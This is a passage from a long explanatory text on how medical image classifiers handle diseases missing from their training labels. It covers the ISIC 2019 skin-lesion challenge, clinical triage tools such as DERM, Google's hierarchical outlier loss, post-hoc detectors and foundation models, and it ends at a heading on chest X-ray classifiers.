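Each of the Alzheimer's studies tested a few systems chosen by one research group. In 2019, 64 teams faced a similar problem in a public contest, and the organizers told them about it in advance.

The International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) keeps a large public archive of dermoscopic images, which doctors take through a magnifying lens that removes glare from the skin. For its 2019 challenge, ISIC supplied 25,331 training images in eight categories: melanoma, basal cell carcinoma, squamous cell carcinoma, ordinary moles (nevi), actinic keratosis (a sun-damaged patch that can turn into cancer), benign keratosis, dermatofibroma (a harmless firm lump) and vascular lesions. ISIC told entrants in the rules that the test would also contain a class missing from the training data, which their systems "must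 be able to identify".

Combalia, Codella and colleagues (2022) analysed the results in *Validation of artificial intelligence prediction models for skin cancer diagnosis*. In *Adaptive class rebalancing and spatial-aware metadata fusion for long-tailed skin lesion classification*, Ma, Han and Liu (2026) counted 2,047 ninth-category images among the 8,238 in the test set. Most of the 2,047 showed scars or inflammatory conditions such as eczema and psoriasis.

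The median algorithm recognised 84% of moles and 65% of melanomas, but only about 1% of lesions of types missing from the training data. On those lesions, the top 25 algorithms averaged 11%, the rate expected from random guessing among nine answers, and the top three recognised about 1%.

### Two causes of a lower score

ISIC ranked the teams by balanced accuracy, the share of correct answers in each category, averaged over the nine categories. The best algorithm scored 82.0% on images from Vienna, part of an older benchmark, and 58.8% on new images from Barcelona, which the organisers chose to be closer to everyday practice.

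Most of the 23-point drop probably has a cause other than unfamiliar diseases. The median score across all submissions was 68% on the Vienna images, 49% on the Barcelona images when only the eight listed categories counted, and 42% when the ninth counted too. The median therefore fell 26 points, about 19 with the change of images and 7 with the inclusion of the missing category.

The images differed in quality, and their sources differed in their mix of diagnoses. The top 25 algorithms recognised 99% of the moles from one Vienna source but none of its melanomas. Combalia and colleagues think this reflects how many moles and melanomas the sources had supplied. This is a distribution shift, like those that affect pneumonia and sepsis models when they are moved between hospitals, and a perfect detector of unlisted diseases would not fix it.

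The 7-point difference understates the problem with the missing category, mostly because the average counts all nine categories equally. Eight categories at 49% and a ninth at 1% average about 44%, even though the ninth held a quarter of the test images and the median algorithm got nearly all of them wrong.

### Looking for the wrong unknowns

The winning team tried the "anything else" class that Li and colleagues later tested with cups and skyscrapers. As *Skin Lesion Classification Using Ensembles of Multi-Resolution EfficientNets with Meta Data* (2019) describes, the team collected 353 outside images and trained its networks on them as a ninth class. They showed healthy skin, warts, cysts and other benign changes. The extra class slightly lowered accuracy on the other eight and caught 0.3% of the unlisted test lesions. (Combalia and colleagues give 1.6% for the top algorithm, which is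 hardly better.)

Training on images of warts does not help a network much in recognising a scar. The images from outside ISIC may also have differed from ISIC's in lighting or camera, in which case a network could pick them out without learning anything about skin disease.

Pacheco, Ali and Trappenberg (2019), in *Skin cancer detection based on deep learning and entropy*, tried two other methods. For one, they relied on a statement by the organisers on the contest's forum that the extra class contained only images of skin. The team trained a network to tell 1,239 patches of bare skin, taken from the training images, from lesions, which it did with 99% accuracy. But scars and psoriasis aren't bare skin, and the filter flagged only 45 test images. Even if all 45 belonged to the unlisted category, they would be only about 2% of it.

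Their other method used entropy to detect evenly split confidences, as Yu and colleagues later did with brain scans. For each diagnosis, the team measured the entropy of correct and incorrect answers on validation images, then flagged test images whose entropy was well above the usual values. This rejected many lesions that were on the list, because moles resemble melanomas and the two carcinomas resemble each other. An even split between mole and melanoma has an entropy of 1 bit, while a scar that gets 95% for basal cell carcinoma and 5% for one other diagnosis has only about 0.3 bits.

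The team then added a check that rejected an image only if the networks' confidences for it looked more like those for the average wrong answer than those for the average right one. The revised rule flagged 579 or 944 images, depending on which set of networks supplied the confidences. But all the wrong answers used for comparison were mistakes about listed lesions, so the check was designed to find confusion among the eight categories and used no data on how the network responds to eczema.

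Other teams used confidence thresholds, anomaly detectors and distances from the centre of each class, judging by the names of their entries on ISIC's leaderboard. One entry that screened images with a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around the training data, came 40th. The ranking doesn't show how much any detector helped or hurt, because the teams' classifiers also differed. None of the methods solved the problem. The images were a hard near-OOD case, since many scars and inflamed patches are pink, like basal cell carcinomas.

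### What the ninth category was worth

The nine categories had equal weight, so a team that ignored the last one, for lesion types missing from the training data, lost at most 11.1 points (100 ÷ 9). Trying to detect these lesions could also lower a team's score, because each lesion of a listed type that a system wrongly rejected counted as an error in its own category.

Let r be the share of unlisted lesions that a detector catches, and f the average share of listed lesions that it wrongly rejects. Let a be the share of those rejected lesions that the classifier would otherwise have diagnosed correctly. Adding the detector changes the balanced accuracy by:

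(r − 8 × f × a) ÷ 9

The 8 appears because catching unlisted lesions can raise the score for only one category, while rejecting listed lesions can lower the scores for the other eight. If the classifier would have been right about half of the listed lesions the detector rejects, the overall score falls when the detector catches unlisted lesions at less than four times the rate at which it rejects listed ones.

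The top 25 algorithms caught 11% of unlisted lesions, which added about 1.2 points to their scores, but they also rejected an average of 5% of lesions in the listed categories. If they would otherwise have classified half of those rejected lesions correctly, the rejections lowered their scores by about 2.2 points, and these teams would have done better on average by never using the ninth answer, which marks a lesion as unlisted. They would break even only if that share were about 27%.

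Plain accuracy, which counts every image equally, would have made it easier for a detector to improve the score. A quarter of the test images showed unlisted conditions, so a detector would only have needed to reject those at about one and a half times the rate at which it wrongly rejected listed ones, again assuming that half of the wrongly rejected images would otherwise have been classified correctly.

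The leaderboard fits this account. It lists Pacheco and colleagues' team in fourth place with the entry that used the bare-skin filter, which rejected almost nothing. The third-placed entry is named "ensemble, ood threshold 100%", which suggests that it also rejected little or nothing.

Still, 11 points would have made a large difference in this contest. The winner scored 63.6%, less than 3 points ahead of second place and about 9 ahead of tenth, so a team with a good detector could have won comfortably. The scoring rule gave teams with weak detectors little reason to use them, but that doesn't explain why nobody had a strong one.

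ISIC reasonably wanted a measure close to how one would judge a dermatologist, who has to give a specific diagnosis, and weighting each diagnosis equally keeps common moles from outweighing rare cancers. But the measure penalizes a melanoma marked "none of the others" as much as a melanoma marked "mole", although in a clinic the first label might send the patient to a specialist and the second might send them home. Under Chow's rule, when the penalty for abstaining equals the penalty for an error, the confidence threshold drops to 1 − 1 = 0, so a system should never abstain on a listed lesion.

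### Dermatologists choosing "none of these"

Combalia and colleagues also tested 18 board-certified dermatologists, each with at least two years of daily experience in dermoscopy. The dermatologists practised online on three rounds of 30 training images, then classified test images in batches of 30. They completed 82 batches, giving 2,460 ratings of 1,269 images. Each batch was meant to include about five images from unlisted categories, but the dermatologists did not know how many to expect.

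| Lesion | Dermatologists | All algorithms | Top three algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 62% | 58% | 70% |
| Basal cell carcinoma | 70% | 80% | 91% |
| Mole | 56% | 76% | 76% |
| Unlisted | 26% | 6% | 1% |

Overall, the best algorithm classified about 19 images per batch correctly, while the dermatologists averaged 15.7. The dermatologists did much better than the algorithms on unlisted lesions but still missed three quarters of them, which is surprising because they regularly see conditions such as scars and eczema.

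The design of the test probably explains part of this. The practice images came from the training set, so none of them showed the ninth category. In a clinic, a dermatologist can also identify psoriasis by looking at the patient's elbows and asking how long the rash has been there. In the test, they had to decide from one magnified photograph that a pink patch belonged to none of the eight listed categories. Many of the unlisted lesions may have been in the archive only because a doctor had found them suspicious enough to photograph.

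So the 26% is a poor guide to how often dermatologists recognise these conditions in practice. Comparing it with the algorithms' results is fairer, because the algorithms had the same images and answer choices, although their developers also had months to prepare for the ninth category.

### Harmless lesions called cancer

The top 25 algorithms labelled 47.1% of the unlisted lesions as cancer: 32.4% as basal cell carcinoma, 7.8% as melanoma and 6.9% as squamous cell carcinoma. The labels varied with the kind of lesion, and the table shows the average share of each kind that received each label.

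| Unlisted group | Basal cell carcinoma | Melanoma | Any of the three cancers | Unlisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scars | 44% | 8% | 57% | 10% |
| Normal variants, such as dark patches | 13% | 31% | 53% | 12% |
| Inflammatory disease | 36% | 3% | 48% | 10% |
| Benign growths | 28% | 6% | 39% | 11% |
| Infections | 12% | 7% | 30% | 14% |

If doctors had followed these answers, about 960 of the 2,047 lesions might have led to a biopsy. But a doctor would overrule many of the answers, since a patient can usually say where a scar came from. The figure is more worrying if the algorithm's answer decides who gets an urgent appointment, because people with scars would then compete for appointments with people who have cancer.

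### Rare cancers called harmless

All the groups in that table are benign, so the ISIC test doesn't measure the opposite mistake, labeling an unlisted cancer as harmless. Other researchers have seldom looked for it either. *Determining the clinical applicability of machine learning models* (2023) reviewed 114 studies of skin cancer classifiers and found that only eight included any of the rarer skin cancers and only one gave separate results for a rarer cancer.

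Lloyd Steele and colleagues tested skin cancer algorithms in 2021 on images that included two dangerous cancers, according to esanum's *Skin cancer detection apps disappoint in rare lesion recognition*. Merkel cell carcinoma is rare and aggressive, and often looks like a harmless pink or red lump. Amelanotic melanoma has little or none of the brown pigment that usually makes a melanoma noticeable. The set contained 28 Merkel cell carcinomas, 35 amelanotic melanomas and, as HealthDay (2021) reported, 53 common harmless growths (28 seborrhoeic keratoses and 25 haemangiomas).

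One of the two systems was a consumer app certified as a medical device and advertised as able to diagnose 95% of skin cancers. It rated 5 of the 28 Merkel cell carcinomas and 8 of the 35 amelanotic melanomas as low-risk, so its sensitivity was 79.4%. It also rated 62% of the harmless growths as high-risk.

An app that outputs only "high risk" or "low risk" can correctly flag a cancer missing from its training data, and this one rated 23 of the 28 Merkel cell carcinomas as high risk. But flagging 62% of all images at random would have caught about 17 of them. On these images, a low-risk result cut the odds of cancer only by about half, which is weak reassurance for someone with a new, fast-growing lump.

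The other system, available only for research, listed five possible diagnoses for each image. It did not list Merkel cell carcinoma for any of the 28 cases, and the researchers suspected that it had not been trained to recognise the disease.

Amelanotic melanoma is an unusual form of a listed disease, like the atypical gout in the joint clinic, so more training images might help. In the ISIC test, the top 25 algorithms recognised 71% of pigmented melanomas and 46% of non-pigmented ones. They classified 27% of the non-pigmented ones as basal cell carcinoma, an error that would still lead a doctor to investigate.

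Consumer apps can also do badly on common cancers. In January 2026, *Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Applications on a Diverse Skin Image Set* reported on three skin apps and ChatGPT. On average, they gave the right diagnosis for 22.1% of images and recognised 46.6% of malignant lesions as malignant. The chance that a cancer is missing from an app's list is one of several reasons not to rely on the app when it classifies a lesion as harmless.

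### Weighing a biopsy against a missed cancer

Suppose 1,000 people have unlisted lesions, and ten of the lesions are rare cancers. About 470 of the 990 people with harmless lesions would get a cancer label at the ISIC algorithms' error rate, and about two of the ten people with cancer would get a harmless label at the consumer app's error rate for Merkel cell carcinoma. These rates come from different systems and the figure of ten cancers is invented, but false alarms would probably outnumber missed cancers by a wide margin in any realistic mix of lesions.

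A missed cancer is far worse for the patient than a false alarm. A biopsy leaves a small scar and some weeks of worry, while a delay in treating Merkel cell carcinoma can be fatal. That is a good reason to make a system err towards flagging cancer, but this approach has limits. The consumer app gave false alarms to most people who had harmless growths and still missed a fifth of the cancers.

Abstention could reduce both harms if a clinician then looks at the lesion, but not if users take "none of the others" to mean "nothing serious". This is a risk with the 2019 data because everything in the ninth category was benign. A developer who tuned a system on those images might reasonably conclude that unlisted lesions are not urgent.

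England's health service already uses DERM, a classifier made by Skin Analytics, to decide which patients with skin lesions need urgent attention. DERM sorts lesions into a fixed list of categories: melanoma, two other common cancers, three precancerous or atypical conditions, and benign. *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025), guidance from NICE, the body that assesses treatments and devices for the service, describes how these labels are used. A dermatologist remotely reviews any case labelled cancer or pre-cancer, while patients whose lesions are labelled benign leave the urgent pathway with advice on what to watch for.

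Merkel cell carcinoma is not on DERM's list of lesion types. This does little harm if the system labels it squamous cell carcinoma, because a dermatologist will see the case. DERM also outputs the most serious type when a lesion has features of several, which makes this outcome more likely. A benign label is more dangerous. NICE allowed three years of use while the company gathers evidence, and asked for safeguards such as regular monitoring and, where necessary, review by a health professional. In December 2025, according to Skin Analytics' *Deploying DERM in NHS Secondary Care*, NHS England recommended that hospitals using DERM move to autonomous use once they have confidence in how it is working locally. Autonomous use removes the second reader, so only the patient or their GP can notice that a benign label was wrong.

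### Unlisted lesions after 2019

The next ISIC challenge, in 2020, only required algorithms to identify melanoma, according to *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Dermoscopic Image Classification* (2021). This avoided the problem of unlisted conditions, because every lesion either is a melanoma or isn't. But "not melanoma" is also a correct answer for Merkel cell carcinoma, another skin cancer, and a patient could easily take it to mean that the lesion is harmless.

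Researchers who wanted to study unlisted lesions had trouble getting test data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Dermatology using Input Perturbation and Subset Scanning* (2021) explains that the 2019 test set was not public, so the researchers removed the two lesion types with the fewest images, dermatofibromas and vascular lesions, from the training data and used them as the unknown diseases. This is a reasonable substitute, but a detector that flags a blood-filled vascular lesion may still fail to flag a scar that looks like basal cell carcinoma.

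ISIC's *MILK10k Benchmark* uses a wider list of 11 categories, including inflammatory and infectious conditions, "other benign" and "other malignant", which covers Merkel cell carcinoma. The test set of 479 lesions contains some specific diagnoses that are missing from the 5,240 training lesions, mostly within the two "other" categories. A system therefore has to recognise that an unfamiliar growth is malignant without having been trained on its type, which is closer to what a patient needs than an answer of "unknown". The list is still closed, since every test lesion belongs to one of the 11 categories. The task is also hard. According to Practical Dermatology's *Multimodal "Toolkit" Enhances AI Detection of Skin Lesions*, the first answer from the dataset creators' own model was right 53.6% of the time.

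The scoring changed too. A system gives each category a separate number and counts as choosing every category that reaches 0.5, so it can choose none. The score for each category is F1, which combines the share of real cases found with the share of positive answers that are right:

F1 = 2 × hits ÷ (2 × hits + misses + false alarms)

Labeling a scar as basal cell carcinoma adds a miss to the scar's correct category and a false alarm to basal cell carcinoma, while choosing no category adds only the miss. For a category with 7 hits, 3 misses and 3 false alarms, F1 is 14 ÷ 20, or 0.70. Without the false alarms, it would be 14 ÷ 17, or 0.82. A team therefore benefits from choosing no category when its system would probably be wrong, whereas in 2019 it did not.

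Some new models still treat unlisted lesions much as the 2019 entrants did. Ma and colleagues' model combines an image network with the patient's age, sex and the lesion's location, and outputs "unknown" when its highest confidence in any category is below 0.6. They report 70.2% accuracy on the 2019 test images. They then improved the model's training, but evaluated the improved version on validation images from the eight listed categories, so that evaluation did not test whether it could detect unlisted lesions.

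They also define balanced accuracy differently from ISIC, averaging sensitivity and specificity within each category before averaging across categories. A system that never answers "unknown" has 0% sensitivity but 100% specificity for the unknown category, so it scores 50% for that category. Under this definition, ignoring unlisted lesions lowers the overall score by at most 5.6 points, half the maximum loss in the original contest.

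## A skin-photograph classifier taught to recognise conditions outside its list

The ISIC entrants had to detect kinds of lesion they had no pictures of. A hospital or company that collects its own data often has some cases of diseases too rare to go on the label list. Google researchers tested whether a classifier could learn from such cases to recognise other rare diseases that were missing from its training data.

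Roy, Ren and colleagues (2021), in *Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?*, used 14,427 cases from 17 sites in California and Hawaii. Medical assistants took up to six photographs per case with consumer cameras, and dermatologists supplied the diagnoses. The label list consisted of the 26 conditions with at least 100 cases each, such as eczema and acne. Together, these 26 conditions made up about 80% of the cases. The remaining cases covered 199 rare conditions, some with only a single case.

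The researchers split the rare conditions into three groups with no condition in common. They trained the network on 68 of them (1,111 cases), tuned it on another 66 (1,082 cases) and tested it on the last 65 (937 cases), together with 1,192 cases of listed conditions. All the cases came from the same collection, so a detector was unlikely to succeed just by picking up differences in camera or lighting, as the ISIC winner's extra class may have done. This makes the benchmark a cleaner test of near-OOD detection than most. It is also slightly harder than the task in a real clinic, where some patients would have one of the 68 rare conditions used in training.

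### Three ways to use rare cases

The simplest remedy is a reject bucket, also called a background class, like the extra class that the ISIC winner used. The developers add a 27th output, "something else", and train it on all the rare cases together. If s₁ to s₂₆ are the raw scores for the listed conditions and s₂₇ is the score for the bucket, softmax gives the probability of an unlisted condition as:

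P(something else | x) = e^s₂₇ ÷ (e^s₁ + … + e^s₂₇)

The drawback is that the network has to learn a single category for 68 conditions that may have nothing in common except being rare.

Outlier exposure adds no output. It trains the network to spread its confidence evenly over the 26 listed conditions whenever it sees a rare one, much as Hein and colleagues did with random noise. For each rare training case, the network receives a penalty:

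Penalty = −(log p₁ + … + log p₂₆) ÷ 26

The penalty is lowest, at about 3.3, when the network assigns each of the 26 listed conditions the same probability, 1/26 or about 3.8%. If it instead assigns 90% to one condition and splits the rest evenly, the penalty is about 5.3. When the classifier is in use, if its highest probability is low, that counts as a sign that the condition is not on the list.

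Roy and colleagues' own method, the hierarchical outlier loss, gives every rare training condition its own output, so the network has 26 + 68 = 94. During training, the network is penalised for giving a low probability to the true condition, and also for giving a low probability to the correct group, listed or rare:

Loss = −log P(true condition | x) − λ × log P(true group | x)

The probability of a group is the sum over its members, and λ sets how much the group matters. The best value they reported was 0.1. For a new patient, the network adds up the 68 rare outputs to get one outlier score. Suppose a patient with an unlisted rash gets these outputs:

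| Output | Probability |
|---|---|
| Eczema | 30% |
| The other 25 listed conditions together | 15% |
| The likeliest rare training condition | 8% |
| The other 67 rare conditions together | 47% |

Eczema is the highest single output by a wide margin, but the outlier score is 8% + 47% = 55%. The patient's condition is not among the 68 rare diagnoses, but the system uses only the sum of their scores and ignores which is highest.

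The group term favours spreading probability in this way. Suppose a training case has a rare condition to which the network gives 8%. If the rare conditions total 55%, the loss is 2.53 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 2.59. If they total only 20%, it is 2.53 + 0.1 × 1.61 = 2.69. Giving probability to the other rare conditions therefore lowers the loss, even though they are wrong for this patient. Roy and colleagues argue that this helps the network recognise conditions absent from its training data.

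### One pair in five

The table shows results for a network first trained on a very large collection of ordinary photographs. Each figure is an average over five training runs, and accuracy is measured only on cases of listed conditions.

| Method | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Top confidence, no rare cases in training | 72.1% | 69.1% |
| Outlier exposure | 72.9% | 68.2% |
| Reject bucket | 75.6% | 72.8% |
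| 68 rare outputs, no group term | 78.3% | 75.6% |
| Hierarchical loss, λ = 0.1 | 79.4% | 74.0% |
| Hierarchical loss, λ = 1 | 71.3% | 50.5% |

An AUROC of 79.4% means that, given one patient with an unlisted condition and one with a listed condition, the network ranks the two in the wrong order about one time in five. With the reject bucket, the figure was about one in four.

Outlier exposure helped very little. A likely reason is that it still relies on the top confidence, which also falls when a patient's rash could be either of two listed conditions. The reject bucket and the rare outputs give the network a separate way to indicate that the patient's condition may not be on the list.

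Splitting the bucket into 68 parts added 2.7 points, which was most of the hierarchical method's advantage over the single bucket. The group term added another 1.1 points, about the same as the variation between training runs. It had a clearer effect on the false positive rate discussed below, which fell from 72.9% to 65.9%. Giving the group term too much weight ruined both detection and diagnosis, because the network then mostly learned to tell listed conditions from rare ones rather than to identify individual diseases.

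The AUROC rose as the classifier was trained on more rare conditions, from 73.1% with 17 of them to 77.4% with 34, 78.7% with 51 and 79.4% with 68. Roy and colleagues see no plateau and expect more rare conditions to help further. That is probably right, but the last two sets of 17 added only 1.3 and 0.7 points, so another 17 may not add much. The number of cases rose along with the number of conditions, so it isn't clear which mattered more.

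Roy and colleagues repeated the comparison with three other kinds of pretraining, two of which used unlabelled skin photographs. The hierarchical loss detected unlisted conditions better than the bucket in all three, by 2.0 to 2.3 points, but accuracy on listed conditions fell by 2.3 to 5.3 points. They had kept the version of each network with the best detection, and they suggest that diagnosis peaked at a different stage of training. A clinic using one of these networks would catch more unlisted conditions but misdiagnose more common ones.

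The cut-off of 100 cases is also awkward because a listed condition with 100 cases is barely more familiar to the network than an unlisted one with 90. Anudeep and Sundaresan (2026), in *MARVEL*, argue that this is why classifiers often confuse uncommon listed conditions with unlisted ones. Their system combines classifiers that favour common, average and uncommon conditions with another that only separates listed from unlisted. On ISIC's 2019 images, it cut the false positive rate by 13% on average compared with earlier methods. But that average also covers damaged images and ordinary photographs, so it is weak evidence of how well the system handles unseen skin conditions, which are harder to detect.

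### Five networks instead of one

Averaging the outlier scores of five networks worked better than using one. Five copies trained with the hierarchical loss reached 81.6%, but they started from the same pretrained network and so tended to make similar mistakes. Roy and colleagues therefore pooled 40 networks with different pretraining and losses, and built an ensemble by repeatedly adding whichever network most improved detection on the 66 tuning conditions. The resulting ensemble of five, all trained with the hierarchical loss, reached 83.0%, with 76.3% accuracy on listed conditions.

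At 83.0%, the ensemble still ranks about one pair in six wrongly. Its false positive rate was 61.4% at a true positive rate of 95%, so a clinic could not rely on the ensemble alone to manage its queue, whether "positive" means listed or unlisted. Suppose 200 of 1,000 patients have unlisted conditions. If "positive" means unlisted, a threshold that flags 190 of them also flags about 490 of the 800 patients with listed conditions. If "positive" means listed, a threshold that flags only 40 of those 800 misses about 123 of the 200 patients with unlisted conditions.

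Roy and colleagues also compared the ensemble with five networks that used a reject bucket and ordinary pretraining. Dermatologists had graded each unlisted condition by its worst possible outcome if left untreated.

| Group | Unlisted cases | Bucket ensemble | Best ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 64 | 81.6% | 89.2% |
| Medium risk | 296 | 77.9% | 81.4% |
| Low risk | 577 | 75.1% | 83.3% |
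| Pale and white skin | 127 | 75.1% | 82.9% |
| Dark brown and black skin | 18 | 77.3% | 94.3% |

The result for high-risk conditions is encouraging, but that category includes urticaria (hives) because it can very occasionally be fatal, so "high risk" doesn't mean that most of these patients were in danger. The 17-point gain on the darkest skin comes from 18 cases with unlisted conditions and 28 with listed ones, out of 1,543 cases with a recorded skin type. That sample is far too small to show that the system works better on dark skin than on pale skin, and Roy and colleagues do not draw that conclusion.

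### What a wrong answer costs

An outlier score has to lead to a decision, so the researchers assigned a cost to each outcome, and a dermatologist checked their choices.

| Patient's condition | System gives a diagnosis | System abstains |
|---|---|---|
| Listed | 0 if right, 1 if wrong | 0.5 |
| Unlisted | 1 | 0 |

The best ensemble had a lower total cost than the bucket ensemble at every threshold. Its cost was lowest when it caught 92% of the unlisted cases.

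Unlike the costs in Chow's rule, these make abstention free when it is justified. If u is the probability that a patient's condition is unlisted and a is the system's accuracy on listed conditions, giving a diagnosis has an expected cost of 1 − a(1 − u), and abstaining costs 0.5(1 − u). The system should therefore abstain when:

(1 − u) × (a + 0.5) < 1

With an accuracy of 76%, this happens once u passes about 21%. A modest suspicion is enough.

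The best threshold also depends heavily on the share of unlisted conditions, which was 44% in the test set. A system that abstained on every patient there would have an average penalty of 0.28, compared with about 0.57 for one that always gave a diagnosis. The low penalty at 92% therefore partly reflects the large share of unlisted conditions. If they made up 20% of cases, as in the original collection, always abstaining would have a penalty of about 0.40 and always diagnosing about 0.39, and a clinic should abstain much less often. The share also differs between clinics.

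In *Does Your Medical Image Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2022), Roy and Ren describe the numbers as simplifications meant to approximate the effect on users' trust. Trust is reasonable to measure, but it is different from harm. Mistaking acne for eczema carries the same penalty of 1 as mistaking a dangerous disease for a harmless one.

### Detectors that need no rare cases

Many developers have no archive of rare conditions, or cannot retrain a model they bought. They can instead use a post-hoc detector, which computes a score, such as the top softmax confidence or the energy, from an already trained network.

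Other post-hoc detectors measure distance in the network's internal features. A nearest-neighbour detector finds the training images whose features are most similar to the new image's and reports the distance to one of them, such as the tenth closest. It doesn't assume the features follow a particular distribution, but it needs a stored copy of the training features.

Mahalanobis distance compares the new image with the average image of each listed condition, allowing for how much each feature normally varies:

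D² = the smallest value, over the listed conditions c, of (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

Here z is the new image's features, μ_c is the average of those features for condition c, and Σ describes how the features vary, separately and together, within conditions. If two unrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 10, a difference of 5 adds 25 to D² in the first feature but only 0.25 in the second.

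On Google's skin photographs, Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 68.1%, below the 72.1% for the classifier's top confidence. Roy and colleagues attribute the lower score to a shortage of data. With 512 features, the covariance matrix Σ contains more than 100,000 separate numbers, and some listed conditions had too few cases to estimate these numbers well.

Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025), in *OpenMIBOOD*, found the opposite order when they tested 24 post-hoc detectors on 14 medical datasets. They built three benchmarks, in which classifiers identified dividing cells in tumour slides, instruments in videos of gallbladder surgery, and Alzheimer's disease in brain MRI scans. The near-OOD images included other tumour types, other surgical instruments, and brains with strokes or tumours. The table gives the AUROC on these images.

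| Score | Cells | Instruments | Brain scans | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top confidence | 55.9% | 50.2% | 53.5% | 53.2% |
| Energy | 56.9% | 40.2% | 49.4% | 48.8% |
| Nearest neighbour | 61.6% | 55.4% | 97.7% | 71.6% |
| Mahalanobis | 63.2% | 76.5% | 96.2% | 78.6% |
| Multi-layer Mahalanobis | 91.8% | 97.1% | 99.5% | 96.1% |

Top confidence and energy were nearly useless, and OpenMax was little better, with an average of 57.1%. The instrument classifier's use of the label "grasper" shows why. On average, it was 79% confident when it gave that label to familiar images, but 94% confident when it gave it to images from robotic surgery on pigs. Unfamiliar instruments landed near the graspers in its internal features, so the classifier used the label for anything that didn't fit elsewhere.

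The 96.1% in the last row is weaker evidence of a solution than it appears. That detector combines Mahalanobis distances from every layer of the network, including early ones that respond to edges and colours. Gutbrod and colleagues set the weights of the layers using examples of unfamiliar images, so the detector did not work from familiar data alone. It also did much worse on a tumour type imaged with the same scanner, at the same institution, as the training slides. Separation was nearly perfect when the scanner and institution changed as well, which suggests that it was largely detecting differences in equipment.

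The nearest-neighbour result on brain scans may have the same problem. The detector also reached 98.8% on people with listed conditions whose scans came from a different scanner or used a different MRI setting. If a hospital bought a new scanner, the system could flag almost everyone. Google's benchmark largely removes this shortcut, which may be another reason Mahalanobis distance did poorly there.

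### Black ink on a red lesion

Far-OOD inputs can be hard to detect, although researchers usually assume they are easier to detect than near-OOD ones. In OpenMIBOOD, top confidence had an AUROC of only 32.5% on the instrument benchmark's far-OOD images, which showed bowel polyps and eye surgery. The classifier confidently assigned many of the polyp images to the class "no instrument", which is arguably the correct answer even though the images were unfamiliar.

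In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a network to separate malignant from benign lesions on ISIC images without ink marks, then tested whether detectors would flag images with them. The AUROC for Mahalanobis distance was 31.5% higher with red ink than with black. The detector was worse at finding black ink even though black stands out more to a person because, unlike red, it doesn't resemble the lesions. The effect is named after an experiment in which people counting passes between players in white failed to notice someone in a black gorilla suit.

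A chest X-ray experiment supports the explanation that detection depends on what a network has learned to use in an image. The researchers trained networks to recognise enlarged hearts, which appear bright, and added small squares to the test images. Detection was better for bright squares than for dark ones. When the researchers retrained the networks on X-rays with artificially darkened hearts, detection became better for dark squares.

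Most of the 40 detectors tested across seven benchmarks did worse when a mark's colour differed from that of the region of interest. On the real skin images, AUROC fell by an average of 7.1 points for feature-based detectors and 1.5 for confidence-based ones. The nearest-neighbour detector dropped from about 86% on red ink to 70% on other colours. Colour seems to be among the highly variable features, and Mahalanobis distance gives less weight to differences in these.

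Although ink is not a disease, missing the marks mattered because the classifier's accuracy fell by 9 points on images with black ink and by 20 on those with purple ink. Randomly changing colours during training did not reliably help, and strong changes lowered accuracy by 5.5 points. Removing the five feature directions most sensitive to colour narrowed the gap for several detectors. The researchers found these directions using colour charts, and the repair carried over to ink, but they still had to know that colour was the problem.

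### Information a detector cannot reach

Li and colleagues argued that a detector fails when the network never learned the features it needs. An audit of skin-lesion classifiers shows that a detector can also fail when the network contains the necessary information. In *Decodable but Not Accessible*, Tran (2026) used 13 trained networks to compute eight scores, including Mahalanobis distance, nearest neighbour and energy, and tested whether the scores could distinguish ISIC's test images from those of another skin collection, PAD-UFES-20. Their average AUROCs were between 0.39 and 0.45, which is worse than guessing, because the PAD-UFES-20 images tended to score as slightly more typical than ISIC's own.

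Yet simple classifiers trained on the same features, with examples from both collections, distinguished the two collections with AUROCs of 0.72 to 0.81. The features did contain the difference, but no general measure of distance or confidence detected it.

This result is limited evidence about ordinary networks, because the developers had trained these networks to make the two collections look alike, as Yu and colleagues did with brain scans. The detectors therefore had to find a difference that the training was meant to hide. For one conventional network, the distance-based scores averaged 0.83, but that network also had 2,048 features instead of 16, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training. Most importantly, the test measured detection of a change in image collection, not of unlisted diseases. Even so, a hospital that adapts a classifier to its own images should check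 the detector again afterwards.

### Have foundation models narrowed the gap?

Foundation models are large networks trained on broad collections of data, so they may keep details that a narrow classifier discards. This can make a large difference on ordinary photographs. In *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) used DINOv2, a network trained on images without labels, with a plain nearest-neighbour score. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, this method wrongly accepted 8.9% of unfamiliar ones on two test sets full of look-alikes, compared with 77% for a model trained to match images with captions.

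Zhao and colleagues suggest that captions rarely require fine visual detail. Further training on the familiar classes made DINOv2 worse on three of four other test sets, which fits Li and colleagues' argument about what narrow training leaves out. But broad training has to cover the subject. In *ICONIC-444* (2026), three detectors based on the caption-trained model CLIP generally did worse than specialised detectors on industrial photographs of almonds.

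Kahya, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pathology Whole-Slide Images*, used a medical foundation model trained on microscope slides and text. For each of two common lung cancers, they averaged the model's representation of the disease's name with its representation of one example slide. They then scored each new slide by its similarity to the closer of the two averages. Applied to whole slides, this method had an AUROC of 95% to 99% for detecting breast, colon and pancreatic cancers, which can look very similar to lung cancer under a microscope. A version that used small patches of each slide was less dependable, with an AUROC of 81% to 96%.

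The method also scored over 97% on harmless lung conditions, including some that mimic cancer. It scored 87% on rare lung cancers, the closest match to an unlisted condition in a clinic. Mahalanobis distance scored 80% on the same slides, which means the new method reduced wrongly ranked pairs from about one in five to one in eight. Both methods started from the same foundation model's representations, so part of the improvement came from how the researchers used the model.

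Foundation models have narrowed the gap for near-OOD cases but have not closed it. Even the 87% may be too high, because the slides of rare and common cancers came from different collections, and differences in staining or scanning could have helped the detector. A fairer test would take both sets of slides from the same laboratories, as Google did with its skin photographs.

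## Chest X-ray classifiers and diseases missing from their labels

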